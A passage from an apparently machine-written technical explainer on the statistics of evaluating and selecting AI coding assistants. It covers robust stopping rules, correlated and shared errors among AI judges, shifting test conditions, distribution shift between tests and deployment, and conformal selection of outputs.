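Time here runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold is roughly the value that one offer in n would exceed if the assumption were right, or 0.95 in the uniform example. If the assumed distribution is far too low, every new best offer passes the threshold, and the agent is following the secretary rule with t₁ as the end of the observation period. If it is far too high, nothing passes in the second phase, and the observation period ends at t₂. The earlier formula x ln(1/x) gives the probability of finding the best offer in both cases. Kehne and Kesselheim choose the two times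 so that

t₁ ln(1/t₁) = t₂ ln(1/t₂) = γ.

They prove that, for many offers, the rule gets at least a share γ of the prophet's result whatever the true distribution is. If the assumption is correct, it gets at least

γ + exp(−t₁) − exp(−t₂).

For γ = 0.2, the times are about 0.08 and 0.77. The agent is then guaranteed 66% of the prophet's result if its assumption is right and 20% if it is wrong. Choosing at random between the optimal rule and the 1/e rule, with the odds set to guarantee the same 20%, would guarantee only 54% if the assumption is right.

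Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Stopping with a Predicted Prior*, independently developed a similar rule in which the threshold for the second phase falls over time. They compute the threshold numerically to get the best trade-off they can from rules of this form. They also consider an agent that wants to maximise its chance of getting the best offer. The highest chance any rule can guarantee is about 58% when the agent has the correct distribution and 37% when the distribution is unknown. They prove that no single rule can achieve both guarantees.

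Kehne and Kesselheim prove the corresponding result for average quality, where the two figures are 74.5% and 37%. To protect against a wrong distribution, an agent has to let some early offers pass, and in the hardest cases for a known distribution, any such delay lowers the agent's result. The agent also can't check the distribution first, because by the time it has seen enough offers, the good ones may be gone. However, the loss they prove is tiny, at most about 0.0001 of the prophet's result. The best known rules lose far more, so it is still unclear how much an agent has to give up.

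If the assumed distribution is only slightly wrong, total variation distance limits the loss. Let P be the assumed distribution of the whole sequence of offers and Q the true one, and suppose that the agent's result always lies in a range of width V. Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance*, show that the average result of a fixed rule under Q is lower than under P by at most

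V × TV(P, Q).

The proof pairs each sequence from P with one from Q so that the two differ with the smallest possible probability, TV(P, Q). The rule gets the same result when the two are identical and loses at most V when they differ.

If the n offers are independent and each one's distribution is off by at most ε, the distance for the whole sequence is at most nε. With 20 offers of quality between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.2 on average, so if it expected an average of 0.92, it will still get at least 0.72. Also applying the bound to the best rule under Q shows that the agent's average is within 0.4 of what it could have achieved with the right distribution. With 100 offers, the bound on the loss is 1, the full range of quality, so it guarantees nothing.

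The same argument applies to a search through stored outputs if the company caps the number of draws, because the cap also limits the total cost of the search. Without a cap, the payoff has no lower limit and the bound does not apply.

Rare, extreme values also make the bound uninformative. Suppose the agent assumes that each of the 20 offers is uniform between 0 and 1, but each actually has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth a million and is uniform otherwise. The total variation distance for the whole sequence is about 0.002, but the range is now a million, so the bound allows a loss of about 2,000, which is roughly the prophet's average. Kehne and Kesselheim argue that distributions that differ only slightly from the assumed one may be among the hardest cases when the goal is a guaranteed share of the prophet's result. To rely on such a rule, the company therefore needs to know a limit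 on how valuable an offer can be, in addition to having a close match on past offers.

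## Dependent samples and conditions that change during testing

Most of the guarantees so far require test results to be independent and to come from a single distribution. Either condition can fail without the other. If assistant D writes ten programs for one random task, each has the same success rate of 0.60, but the results are dependent. Suppose instead that the company gives A a new random task every time, but the provider updates A halfway through the test and its success rate drops from 0.80 to 0.70. These results are independent but come from two distributions.

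Hoeffding's inequality still holds despite the update, because it allows each observation to have its own distribution. But the average now estimates 0.75, which is not A's success rate either before or after the update. For the ten programs on one task, the inequality gives no guarantee about D's overall rate.

### What correlated samples are worth

Suppose that n results each have variance σ² and that every two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

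Var(average) = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ = 0.1, then 100 results are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent ones. A thousand are equivalent to 9.9, and the equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ = 10, however many results there are.

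The formula is exact for the variance, but putting m into Hoeffding's inequality does not give a valid bound. Suppose a fault in the test system copies a single result 100 times with probability 0.1, and otherwise the 100 results are independent. The correlation is again 0.1. If the success rate is 0.80, all 100 results are failures about 2% of the time, but Hoeffding's inequality with nine samples would give an upper bound of about one in 100,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also warns that using an effective sample size in a binomial formula is only a rough approximation.

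### Several answers to one prompt

If the model starts afresh each time, its answers to one prompt are independent given that prompt, so 100 answers count as 100 independent samples for estimating which answer would win a vote on that prompt. They are correlated only when used to estimate the system's average over all prompts, because they share one prompt's difficulty.

D's success rate is 1 on half of the tasks and 0.20 on the others, so the rate's variance between tasks is 0.16. The variance of a single result is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the results of two programs for the same task have a correlation of 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. Ten programs for each task therefore estimate D's average success rate about as precisely as 1.4 independent results per task. If the company sets 20 tasks and draws ten programs for each, its 200 results are equivalent to about 29 independent ones.

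Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of variance. With n tasks and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

(variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n.

For D, this variance is (0.16 + 0.08/K)/n. Collecting ten answers per task instead of one reduces the variance by 30%, while using ten times as many tasks would reduce it by 90%. The company can still use all the answers safely if it averages them within each task and treats each average as one observation. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, with n as the number of tasks.

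Tasks can also be related to one another. The reading benchmark DROP asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, each rule generates about 45 questions, and a model's results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.90. The whole benchmark therefore gives about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for the correlation increases the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, and none of the four closest comparisons between top models remains statistically significant.

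For rare failures, the number of prompts matters more than the number of responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts led to a harmful response, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. With no failures, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 3/328, or 0.9%. Using all 1,640 responses instead would have given 0.18%, which the data would not have supported.

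Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly also adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference. On the main benchmark, repeated ratings of an item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 even among items with the same true label, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Repetition gives a more precise estimate of how a judge tends to rate an item, but that tendency may be wrong. A statistical model that treated the ratings as independent given the true label produced 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate that missed the actual rate in all 42 settings.

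### Errors that models share

Asking different models may not give independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

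In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

The effective sample size requires a different measure, the correlation between the questions on which two models err. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine votes worth 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent errors would have given the panel about 94%. On two related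 datasets, the panel did worse than the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points. (Kohli identified the best model using the human labels, which a company without trusted labels could not do.)

Newer models do not seem to solve the problem of correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which made their votes equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Shared errors also affect significance tests. On one part of the benchmark, treating all the votes of the ten small judges as independent made a difference between two systems look significant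 in 28% of samples where a test that counted each pair of responses once found no significant difference.

A panel of judges can be useful even when their errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations that were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

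The effective number of votes does not determine how accurate a majority vote is. Take two large panels whose members are each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.25:

- In the first panel, every member errs on the same one question in 17, and each errs independently on 15% of the rest. A vote of many members is right about 94% of the time.
- In the second panel, members never err on half of the questions and err independently 40% of the time on the other half. A vote of many members is almost always right, because the correct answer has a majority on every question.

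By the formula, each panel is worth at most four votes. But only the first has questions that most members get wrong, and more votes can't help with those. A company therefore needs trusted answers to a sample of questions to find out how much a panel improves accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a sample to choose the voting method too.

Correlation between models is an advantage when the aim is to compare them on shared tasks. The variance of the difference between two assistants' results is

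Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

With equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves this figure compared with separate tasks. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but the formula in the paper gives a half.)

### Choosing between models without labels

Some methods use agreement between models to decide whose output to keep. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SMOOTHIE*, turn each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The method assumes that the models' deviations from the ideal output average zero and are independent of each other. Let eᵢ be model i's average squared distance from the ideal output, and δᵢⱼ the average squared distance between the outputs of models i and j. Then δᵢⱼ = eᵢ + eⱼ, and with three models

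e₁ = ½(δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃).

All the distances on the right are observable, so the method can estimate each model's error without seeing a correct answer.

Shared errors can reverse the resulting ranking, because two models that make the same mistakes are close to each other and therefore look accurate. Suppose the true errors are 1, 2 and 2, so the first model is best. If the deviations of the second and third models have covariance c, then δ₂₃ is 4 − 2c instead of 4. The formula then gives an error of 1 + c for the first model and 2 − c for the other two. Once c exceeds 0.5, which is a correlation of 0.25, the best model ranks last.

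In experiments, the method found the best of four or five models in nine of 14 cases, while random choice would have found it in about three. The assumption matters most when the candidates include several versions of one model, because these are likely to share errors.

### How changing conditions can reverse a ranking

Suppose the company tests A and B over an easy week and a hard week. A succeeds on 90% of the tasks in the easy week and 70% in the hard one, while B succeeds on 85% and 65%. A is better by 0.05 in both weeks. The company gives A 100 tasks in the easy week and 300 in the hard week, and B 300 and 100. The expected averages are

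A: (100 × 0.90 + 300 × 0.70) / 400 = 0.75;

B: (300 × 0.85 + 100 × 0.65) / 400 = 0.80.

B comes out ahead, and more tasks in the same proportions would only make the company more confident of the wrong answer.

Srisawad, Branke and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Identifying the Best Arm in the Presence of Global Environment Shifts*, give the general formula. If conditions in period j raise every system's average by sⱼ, they change the observed difference between A and B by

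Σ sⱼ × (A's share of its trials in period j − B's share of its trials in period j).

Here the shifts are +0.10 and −0.10, and the sum is −0.10, which outweighs A's true lead of 0.05. Adaptive methods are prone to such imbalances because they give more trials to whichever system currently looks better. In simulations with large shifts, error rates fell much more slowly for several adaptive methods than for testing every system in turn.

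Interleaved random assignment fixes the imbalance. The company divides its trials into blocks of four and tests each assistant once per block, in random order. Every assistant then has almost the same share of its trials in each period, so the shifts cancel when the assistants are compared. The order is random because a fixed rotation could match a pattern in the conditions. For example, if every fourth request came from the same customer, one assistant would get all of that customer's requests.

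If the company can give the same task to all four assistants at once, each comparison takes place under identical conditions. The earlier guarantee for shared tasks, with 3,276 tasks per assistant, then still holds however the overall level moves, provided that A keeps its lead of at least 0.05. (The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's bound to sequences in which conditions may depend on past results.)

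### Shifting Means

With live traffic, the company may have to send each request to only one assistant. Zierahn and colleagues study this case under the name Shifting Means. In round t, system a has the mean

μₜ,ₐ = Bₜ − Δₐ,

where Δₐ is its fixed gap to the best system and Bₜ is a shift common to all systems. The selector never observes Bₜ, which can change in every round and depend on past results. The selector does know a limit U on the size of every mean, and a limit σ² on the noise, in the sub-Gaussian sense.

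No rule that picks the next system deterministically can work against every such sequence of shifts. An adversary that can predict that system a is next can set Bₜ = Δₐ. Every result then has mean zero, whichever system is tested, so the averages contain no information about the gaps. This applies to Track-and-Stop, because past results determine its next choice.

Its stopping test also fails. If the test ignores the shifts, it underestimates the noise. In an informal calculation for a simple test between two means, shifts that double the variance raise an error limit of δ to √δ, for example from 5% to 22%. If the test instead allows for an unknown shift in every round, suitable shifts can account for any result, so the data fit every ranking equally well and the test never stops.

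The method that Zierahn and colleagues propose, ISM, chooses systems at random and weights the results by the inverse of the probability of choosing them. With two assistants and equal probabilities, a result X from A counts as 2X and one from B as −2X. The expected value in a round is

½ × 2μ_A − ½ × 2μ_B = μ_A − μ_B.

In the two-week example, this is 0.05 in both weeks because the shift cancels out. The adversary may know the probabilities but cannot know which assistant the next draw will select.

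To decide when to stop, ISM uses imaginary bets like those in CITE, with a separate stake for each ordered pair of systems. Each stake grows when the weighted results favour the first system in the pair. ISM uses U and σ² to set the bets so that, whatever the shifts, the stake does not grow on average if the first system is no better than the second. In that case, the stake has at most a δ/(K − 1) chance of ever reaching (K − 1)/δ, which is 60 for four assistants and δ = 0.05. ISM chooses a system once its stakes against all the others are at or above this level. A wrong choice requires one of the K − 1 weaker systems to reach that level against the best one, so by the union bound the probability of a wrong choice is at most δ.

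ISM uses its current estimates of the gaps to decide how often to test each system, with some extra random testing so that it neglects none. As δ goes to zero, the expected number of trials is at most about

4(σ² + U²) × (1/Δ_min² + Σ 1/Δₐ²) × ln(1/δ),

where the sum runs over the rivals and Δ_min is the smallest gap. For the four coding assistants, the middle factor is the 925 from before. It is never more than K/Δ_min², so the cost is on the order of K(σ² + U²)/Δ_min² for a given δ. The U² appears because each weighted result contains the common level as well as the system's own quality. The level cancels on average but adds noise. Zierahn and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on U, and that for gaps much smaller than U, ISM is within a factor of about 20 of the best possible.

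In a simulation with gaps of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.10 and an error limit of 10%, ISM needed about 29,000 trials on average. Track-and-Stop needs about 4,000 for the same gaps when the success rates stay constant. Part of the difference comes from setting U = 1. For pass-or-fail results, a company could subtract 0.5 from each and set U = 0.5, reducing σ² + U² from 1.25 to 0.5. A company that can test all the assistants on the same task does not need ISM.

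### What has to stay fixed

Shifting Means is one of several models of changing conditions. Each needs something to stay fixed, or there would be no best system to find:

| Model | What may change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting Means | The common level, in every round | The gaps between systems |
| Known environment changes | The common level, at times the selector can see | The gaps between systems |
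| Contaminated samples | A small share of the results, in any way | Each system's distribution of genuine results |
| Adversarial rewards | Every result | Only what the definition of "best" requires, such as a long-run limit |

The table's condition for Shifting Means is stricter than ISM needs to keep its error limit. The gaps can vary as long as the same system is best in every round, but ISM then has no guarantee on the number of trials. If A were better on weekdays and B at weekends, neither would be best in every round, and the company would have to decide how much weight to give each period.

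When the selector knows when conditions change, it can compare systems within each period. In the example with two weeks, A leads 0.90 to 0.85 in one week and 0.70 to 0.65 in the other, so the company recovers the right ranking despite the unequal sampling. Srisawad and colleagues do this with a regression that estimates the systems' qualities and the shifts together. A period is informative only if it has at least two trials, because a single result can't separate the shift from the system's quality.

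Contamination affects individual results instead of the common level. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) assumes that each result has a probability ε of being replaced by an arbitrary value, for instance through a recording error. One such value can move an average by any amount, so the goal is to find the system whose genuine results have the highest median. With ε = 0.1, the median of the contaminated distribution always lies between about the 44th and 56th percentiles of the genuine one. Using the median is appropriate when extreme values are false, but not when they are the rare, genuine disasters discussed earlier.

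More samples do not remove this uncertainty. Suppose A's marks are spread evenly from 70 to 90 and B's from 67 to 87, so the medians differ by 3 points. Contamination of 10% can move each median 1.1 points toward the other, which leaves an effective gap of 0.8. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effective gap, so the comparison takes about 15 times as many as with clean data. If the medians differed by only 2 points, the effective gap would be negative, and no number of samples could guarantee the right choice. An adversary that knows all the genuine results in advance makes the problem no harder than one that fixes the false values beforehand. If it can also choose which results to corrupt, the problem becomes harder by at most about a factor of two.

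Pass-or-fail results call for the mean instead. A false value can only be 0 or 1, which limits how far it can shift the mean. Once ε reaches about 4.8%, an adversary can make B look as good as A by changing some of A's results to failures and some of B's to successes.

In the adversarial model, every result can change arbitrarily, so the best system may depend on when the test ends. Suppose A leads by 0.10 per task for the first 600 tasks and B leads by 0.20 per task from then on. A has the higher total if the test ends before task 900, and B if it ends later. Srisawad and colleagues describe two definitions of the best system from earlier work. Under the first, the best system has the highest total over a set number of rounds. Random sampling and inverse weighting give unbiased estimates of these totals. The second assumes that each system's results approach a limit, and the best system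 is the one with the highest limit. If the speed of convergence is unknown, no finite test can establish which system that is.

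## When deployment differs from the tests

Conditions may stay constant during testing and then change in deployment, so the assistant that does best in the tests can be the wrong choice even if the results are accurate. The size of the lead the company needs depends on how much deployment may differ from the tests and on what the company knows about the difference.

### How large a lead must be to survive any shift

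Give A and B the same random task, and let L be A's quality minus B's, a number between −1 and 1. In the tests, L averages Δ. Suppose that the joint distribution of tasks and results in deployment is within total variation distance ε of the one in the tests. As with the stopping rules earlier, an average can fall by at most this distance times the range of possible values. That range is 2 for L, so its average falls by at most 2ε. A's lead in deployment is therefore at least

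Δ − 2ε,

and A stays ahead whenever Δ > 2ε.

For pass-or-fail results, no smaller lead is safe. Let a be the probability that only A succeeds on a task, and b the probability that only B does. Since Δ = a − b, a is at least Δ. Now suppose that in deployment, tasks that only B can solve replace some of those that only A can solve, and that the replaced tasks make up a share Δ/2 of the total. The total variation distance of this shift is Δ/2, and it lowers A's lead by 2 × Δ/2, to zero. If Δ is 2ε or less, a shift of this size is within the allowed distance. (With finer grades, a somewhat smaller lead can be safe, because A may never beat B by a full point on any task.)

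More tests do not change this condition. With n shared tasks, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that A's true lead is at most √(2 ln(20)/n) below the observed one. If the observed lead is 0.05, the company needs about 6,700 tasks to guarantee at that confidence level that A stays ahead for ε = 0.01, and about 60,000 for ε = 0.02. If ε is 0.025 or more, no number of tasks is enough.

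### When a shift reverses the ranking

Suppose that 90% of the test tasks are easy and 10% are hard. A succeeds on 85% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, and B on 78% and 48%. In the tests, A leads by 0.80 to 0.75. If h is the share of hard tasks in deployment, A's lead there is

0.07(1 − h) − 0.13h = 0.07 − 0.20h.

B takes the lead once hard tasks exceed 35%. If half the tasks are hard, B is ahead by 0.63 to 0.60.

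Raising the share of hard tasks from 10% to 35% is a shift of 0.25 in total variation, ten times the worst-case threshold of 0.025. In the worst case, every replaced task turns a win for A into a win for B, which changes L by 2. Replacing an average easy task with an average hard one changes it by only 0.20. If only the mix of task types changes, a shift of ε lowers the lead by at most ε times the difference between A's best and worst leads on any type. The company can't rely on this bound if the hard tasks in deployment differ in kind from those in the tests.

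The company could easily miss B's advantage on hard tasks. Only about 100 of the 1,000 test tasks are hard, and on these B's lead of 0.13 has a standard error of about 0.07 if the two assistants' results are independent. Testing on more hard tasks would settle whether B is better at them, but would not show how many hard tasks the company will have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem to the same effect, that in some problems no amount of judged test data can make up for the lack of a sample from deployment.

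Collecting that sample can take little work, because nobody has to judge any programs. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen requests are hard, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 0.32 on the share of hard tasks, so A is still the better choice. This works only if the company can recognise a hard task from the request. If the share remains uncertain, the company also needs a rule for deciding under that uncertainty.

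### Reweighting the tests

A company that knows the mix of tasks in deployment can correct its test results for it. Let p(x) be the probability of task type x in the tests, q(x) its probability in deployment, and f(x) an assistant's success rate on it. Importance weighting multiplies each result by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). The weighted average is then right on average, because

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × f(x) = Σ q(x) f(x).

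If half the tasks in deployment are hard, each easy test gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard test a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted results average 0.60 for A and 0.63 for B, which match their averages in deployment.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If each result has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². The effective sample size is therefore

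m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

With 900 easy and 100 hard tests, this is 1,000²/2,778, or 360. The effective sample is smaller by a factor of about 2.8 because 100 hard tests now represent half the work. If only 1% of the 1,000 tests were hard, the effective sample size would be about 40. Unlike the effective sample size for correlated results, this one can be used directly in Hoeffding's inequality, since the results are still independent. A company that knows the mix before testing can avoid the loss by testing equal numbers of easy and hard tasks.

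*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out a more basic limit, which is that weighting doesn't apply where the tests fail to cover deployment. If a type never appears in the tests, p(x) is zero and there is no result to weight. Suppose that such tasks make up a share s of deployment, and that A leads by Δ on the rest. A's lead on the untested tasks could be as low as −1, so its overall lead is only guaranteed to be at least

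(1 − s)Δ − s.

For Δ = 0.05, this is positive only if untested types make up less than 4.8% of the work. Methods that transform the inputs until test and deployment inputs look alike don't help either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that matching the inputs can't supply labels for cases about which the original data contain no information.

### Changed tasks and changed results on the same task

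Importance weighting assumes that each assistant does as well on a given task in deployment as it did in the tests. Researchers call a shift that meets this condition covariate shift, because only the inputs change. The condition fails if the provider updates A, or if a new version of a software library breaks programs that used to work.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives an error bound for classifiers with a separate term for each kind of change. One is twice the total variation distance between the inputs, and the other is twice the average change in label probabilities on the same input. The 2ε condition extends in the same way. If the distribution of tasks shifts by at most ε, and each assistant's success rate on a given deployment task differs from its rate in the tests by at most η on average, A stays ahead whenever

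Δ > 2ε + 2η.

The company can tell whether the tasks have changed by looking at a sample of requests, but to detect changed results on the same task, it has to judge programs produced in deployment.

Whether two tasks count as the same depends on what the company records about them. If it records only the programming language and request length, a change in how users phrase their requests looks like a change in quality on the same task. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested how phrasing affects four language models in seven economic decision problems, each with 40 descriptions that left the payoffs unchanged. They fitted a simple model of a language model's choices to some of the descriptions, applied it to a new one, and compared it with a model fitted directly to the new description. The two fitted models' joint distributions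 of predicted and actual choices differed by an average of 0.349 in total variation. The distance was 0.052 for choices between lotteries and 0.525 for two games about sharing money or trusting another player.

These distances compare two fitted models, so the company can't use them as ε or η. But they suggest that results from one style of prompt may poorly predict results from another, especially for tasks with a social element.

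### What the available data cannot settle

Instead of using one assistant for everything, the company could choose between A and B for each task. It would train a rule on the judged test results to predict which assistant will do better, perhaps with the help of a sample of unjudged deployment tasks. Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it solvable:

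- Similar inputs: for any two rules under consideration, the tasks on which they disagree are about as common in deployment as in the tests.
- A good shared rule: at least one of the rules has a low error rate in both settings.
- Covariate shift: the right choice for a given task is the same in both settings.

Earlier work had shown that learning can carry over from tests to deployment if the inputs are similar and a single rule works well in both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition, whatever the learning method.

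Similar inputs and covariate shift are not enough. For example, suppose the company rates tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1 and considers rules that use A below some cutoff and B above it. The possible difficulties are closely spaced points. The tests contain only the odd-numbered points, and deployment contains only the even-numbered ones. Any range of difficulties is about equally common in both settings, so the inputs are similar in the required sense. B is better on every test task.

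In one possible world, B is also better on all the even-numbered points, and in another, A is better on them. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no task appears in both testing and deployment. The company sees the same data in either world, and its rule's error rates on the deployment tasks in the two worlds add up to 1. In at least one world, the rule therefore has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on half or more of the deployment tasks. The total variation distance between the test and deployment tasks is 1, even though the two sets are similar as measured by every rule under consideration.

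Assuming covariate shift and a good shared rule is not enough to identify the better assistant, for a related reason. If deployment tasks come from a narrow range that is rare in the tests, a rule can be wrong throughout that range and still look almost perfect in testing. Knowing that a good shared rule exists is then not enough to determine which assistant is better in that range.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting can make a good rule worse. Suppose the tests cover difficulties from 0 to 1 evenly, while deployment contains only tasks above 0.95. In the tests, A is better except between 0.85 and 0.95. The best cutoff rule for the tests uses A below 0.85 and B above it, which is wrong only for the 5% of tasks above 0.95. Reweighting gives all the weight to those tasks, so the company uses A for them. If A is still better there in deployment, the reweighted rule is always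 right and the original rule is always wrong. If B has become better there, the original rule is always right and the reweighted rule is always wrong. The second case violates covariate shift, but the company has the same data in both cases.

Even when the assumptions are very favourable, the company may need many samples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the required number can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. In one version of the result, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* describes, either "always use A" or "always use B" is perfect in deployment, and no task is more than twice as common there as in the tests. With M possible tasks, an error rate of at most ε and a probability of failure of at most δ, the number of tests and unjudged deployment tasks together must be at least

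√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × M).

For a million possible tasks and ε = δ = 0.05, this is about 894. A test result is informative here only if the same task also appears in the deployment sample, which is rare when there are many possible tasks. Judging a single task from deployment would settle the question.

### Assumptions that make transfer possible

The standard error bound in domain adaptation contains a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve in the test and deployment settings. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) notes that this term is unavoidable in the worst case and that learners generally can't estimate it without labels from deployment. He studies learners that may refuse to return a rule when the inputs have changed too much, but must return one when the input distribution hasn't changed. This protects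 the company against some changes in its tasks, but not against changed results on the same task, because the error guarantee for an accepted rule still contains λ.

To do better, researchers assume more about how the two settings are related. One such assumption is smoothness, which means that similar tasks have the same right choice. The company can then copy the right choice from the most similar test task, without any data from deployment. The survey gives a number of tests that is sufficient for this method under covariate shift, provided that the tests cover deployment well enough. That number grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a task. For example, suppose that each task has two features between 0 and 1, that tasks with different right choices are at least 0.1 apart, and that no region is more than twice as common in deployment as in the tests. The formula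 then gives about 1.4 trillion tests for a 10% error rate with 90% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

*Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) instead assumes that the learner has a set of possible ways to describe the inputs, and that at least one of them carries over to the new setting. Under that description, every deployment task resembles some test task, and tasks that resemble each other have the same right choice. For example, if only the length of a task determines which assistant is better, the company can use Python tests to choose an assistant for C++, even if it has never tested a C++ task.

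The difficulty is to find the right description. Suppose the company is considering two, the length of the task and the number of files it involves:

- If only length predicts the test results well, the tests alone are enough.
- If both predict them well, but deployment tasks involve far more files than any test task, a sample of unjudged deployment tasks rules out the number of files.
- If both predict the test results well and cover the deployment tasks, but recommend different assistants there, the company has to judge some deployment tasks. It needs only enough of them to tell which description is right.

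The guarantees are for large samples and require the set to contain a suitable description. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) instead assumes that some representation of the inputs has the same distribution in both settings among inputs with the same right answer. The answers themselves may become more or less common. Here too, the company needs a reason from outside its test results to believe the assumption.

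### Deciding which outputs to accept

The company can also decide output by output, accepting some programs and sending the rest to an engineer. Conformal selection does this with a limit on wrong acceptances. The company first collects n calibration outputs that have both a score and a trusted judgment. For a new output with score s, it computes

p = (1 + number of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least s) / (n + 1),

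and accepts the output if p ≤ α. If the new output and the calibration outputs are exchangeable, the probability that the new output is unacceptable and the company accepts it is at most α.

If the new output is unacceptable, the proof ranks it by score among the n other unacceptable outputs, and p is its rank divided by n + 1. At most α(n + 1) of these outputs can rank low enough to be accepted, and by exchangeability each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the new one.

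This limits wrong acceptances as a share of all outputs. To limit them as a share of the accepted outputs, the company can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The company sorts the p-values of m new outputs, finds the largest k for which the kth-lowest p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the k outputs with the lowest p-values. The expected share of unacceptable outputs among the accepted outputs is then at most α.

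Suppose that across all tasks, 20% of programs are correct and the earlier scorer gives them 0.9, 1% are wrong and get 1.0, and the rest are wrong and get 0. Among 999 calibration programs, about 10 are wrong but score 1.0, so a new program that scores 0.9 or more has p = 11/1,000 = 0.011. Of 100 new programs for different tasks, about 21 score that high. The company accepts all 21 if 0.011 is at most 0.21α, so α must be at least about 5.2%. On average, about one of the 21 (4.8%) is wrong.

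Exchangeability fails if the company calibrates on ordinary programs and then applies the rule to best-of-100 winners, because selection shifts the distribution. A winner that scores 1.0 still gets p = 0.011, even though 63% of winners are wrong. The company should calibrate on other best-of-100 winners instead.

A different mix of tasks also breaks exchangeability, but under covariate shift the company can repair the p-value with importance weights. Suppose we know the n + 1 outputs but not which one is new. The probability that a given output is the new one is now proportional to its weight q(x)/p(x). The company therefore replaces the counts with sums of weights:

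p = (w_new + total weight of unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least s) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration outputs).

Suppose the company calibrates on 900 easy and 100 hard tasks, and 9 of the easy and 6 of the hard programs are overrated. Without weights, a new program with a high score has a p-value of 16/1,001, or 0.016. If half the tasks in deployment are hard, the weighted p-value for a hard task is

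(5 + 9 × 0.56 + 6 × 5) / (5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.040.

At α = 0.02, the company would accept the program without weighting, but with weighting it would send the program to an engineer. For a type of task that is extremely rare in the tests, w_new is so large that p approaches 1 and the method rejects the program, a safeguard that an importance-weighted average lacks.

The repair depends on correct weights, and it doesn't account for changed results on the same task. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also loses its finite-sample guarantee with weighted p-values, because the weights change how the p-values depend on one another. The company therefore needs a modified procedure. If it instead uses the basic method and ignores the shift, the probability of a wrong acceptance is at most α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the new output and its quality with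 and without the shift. The bound follows from the definition of that distance.

### When models recognise tests

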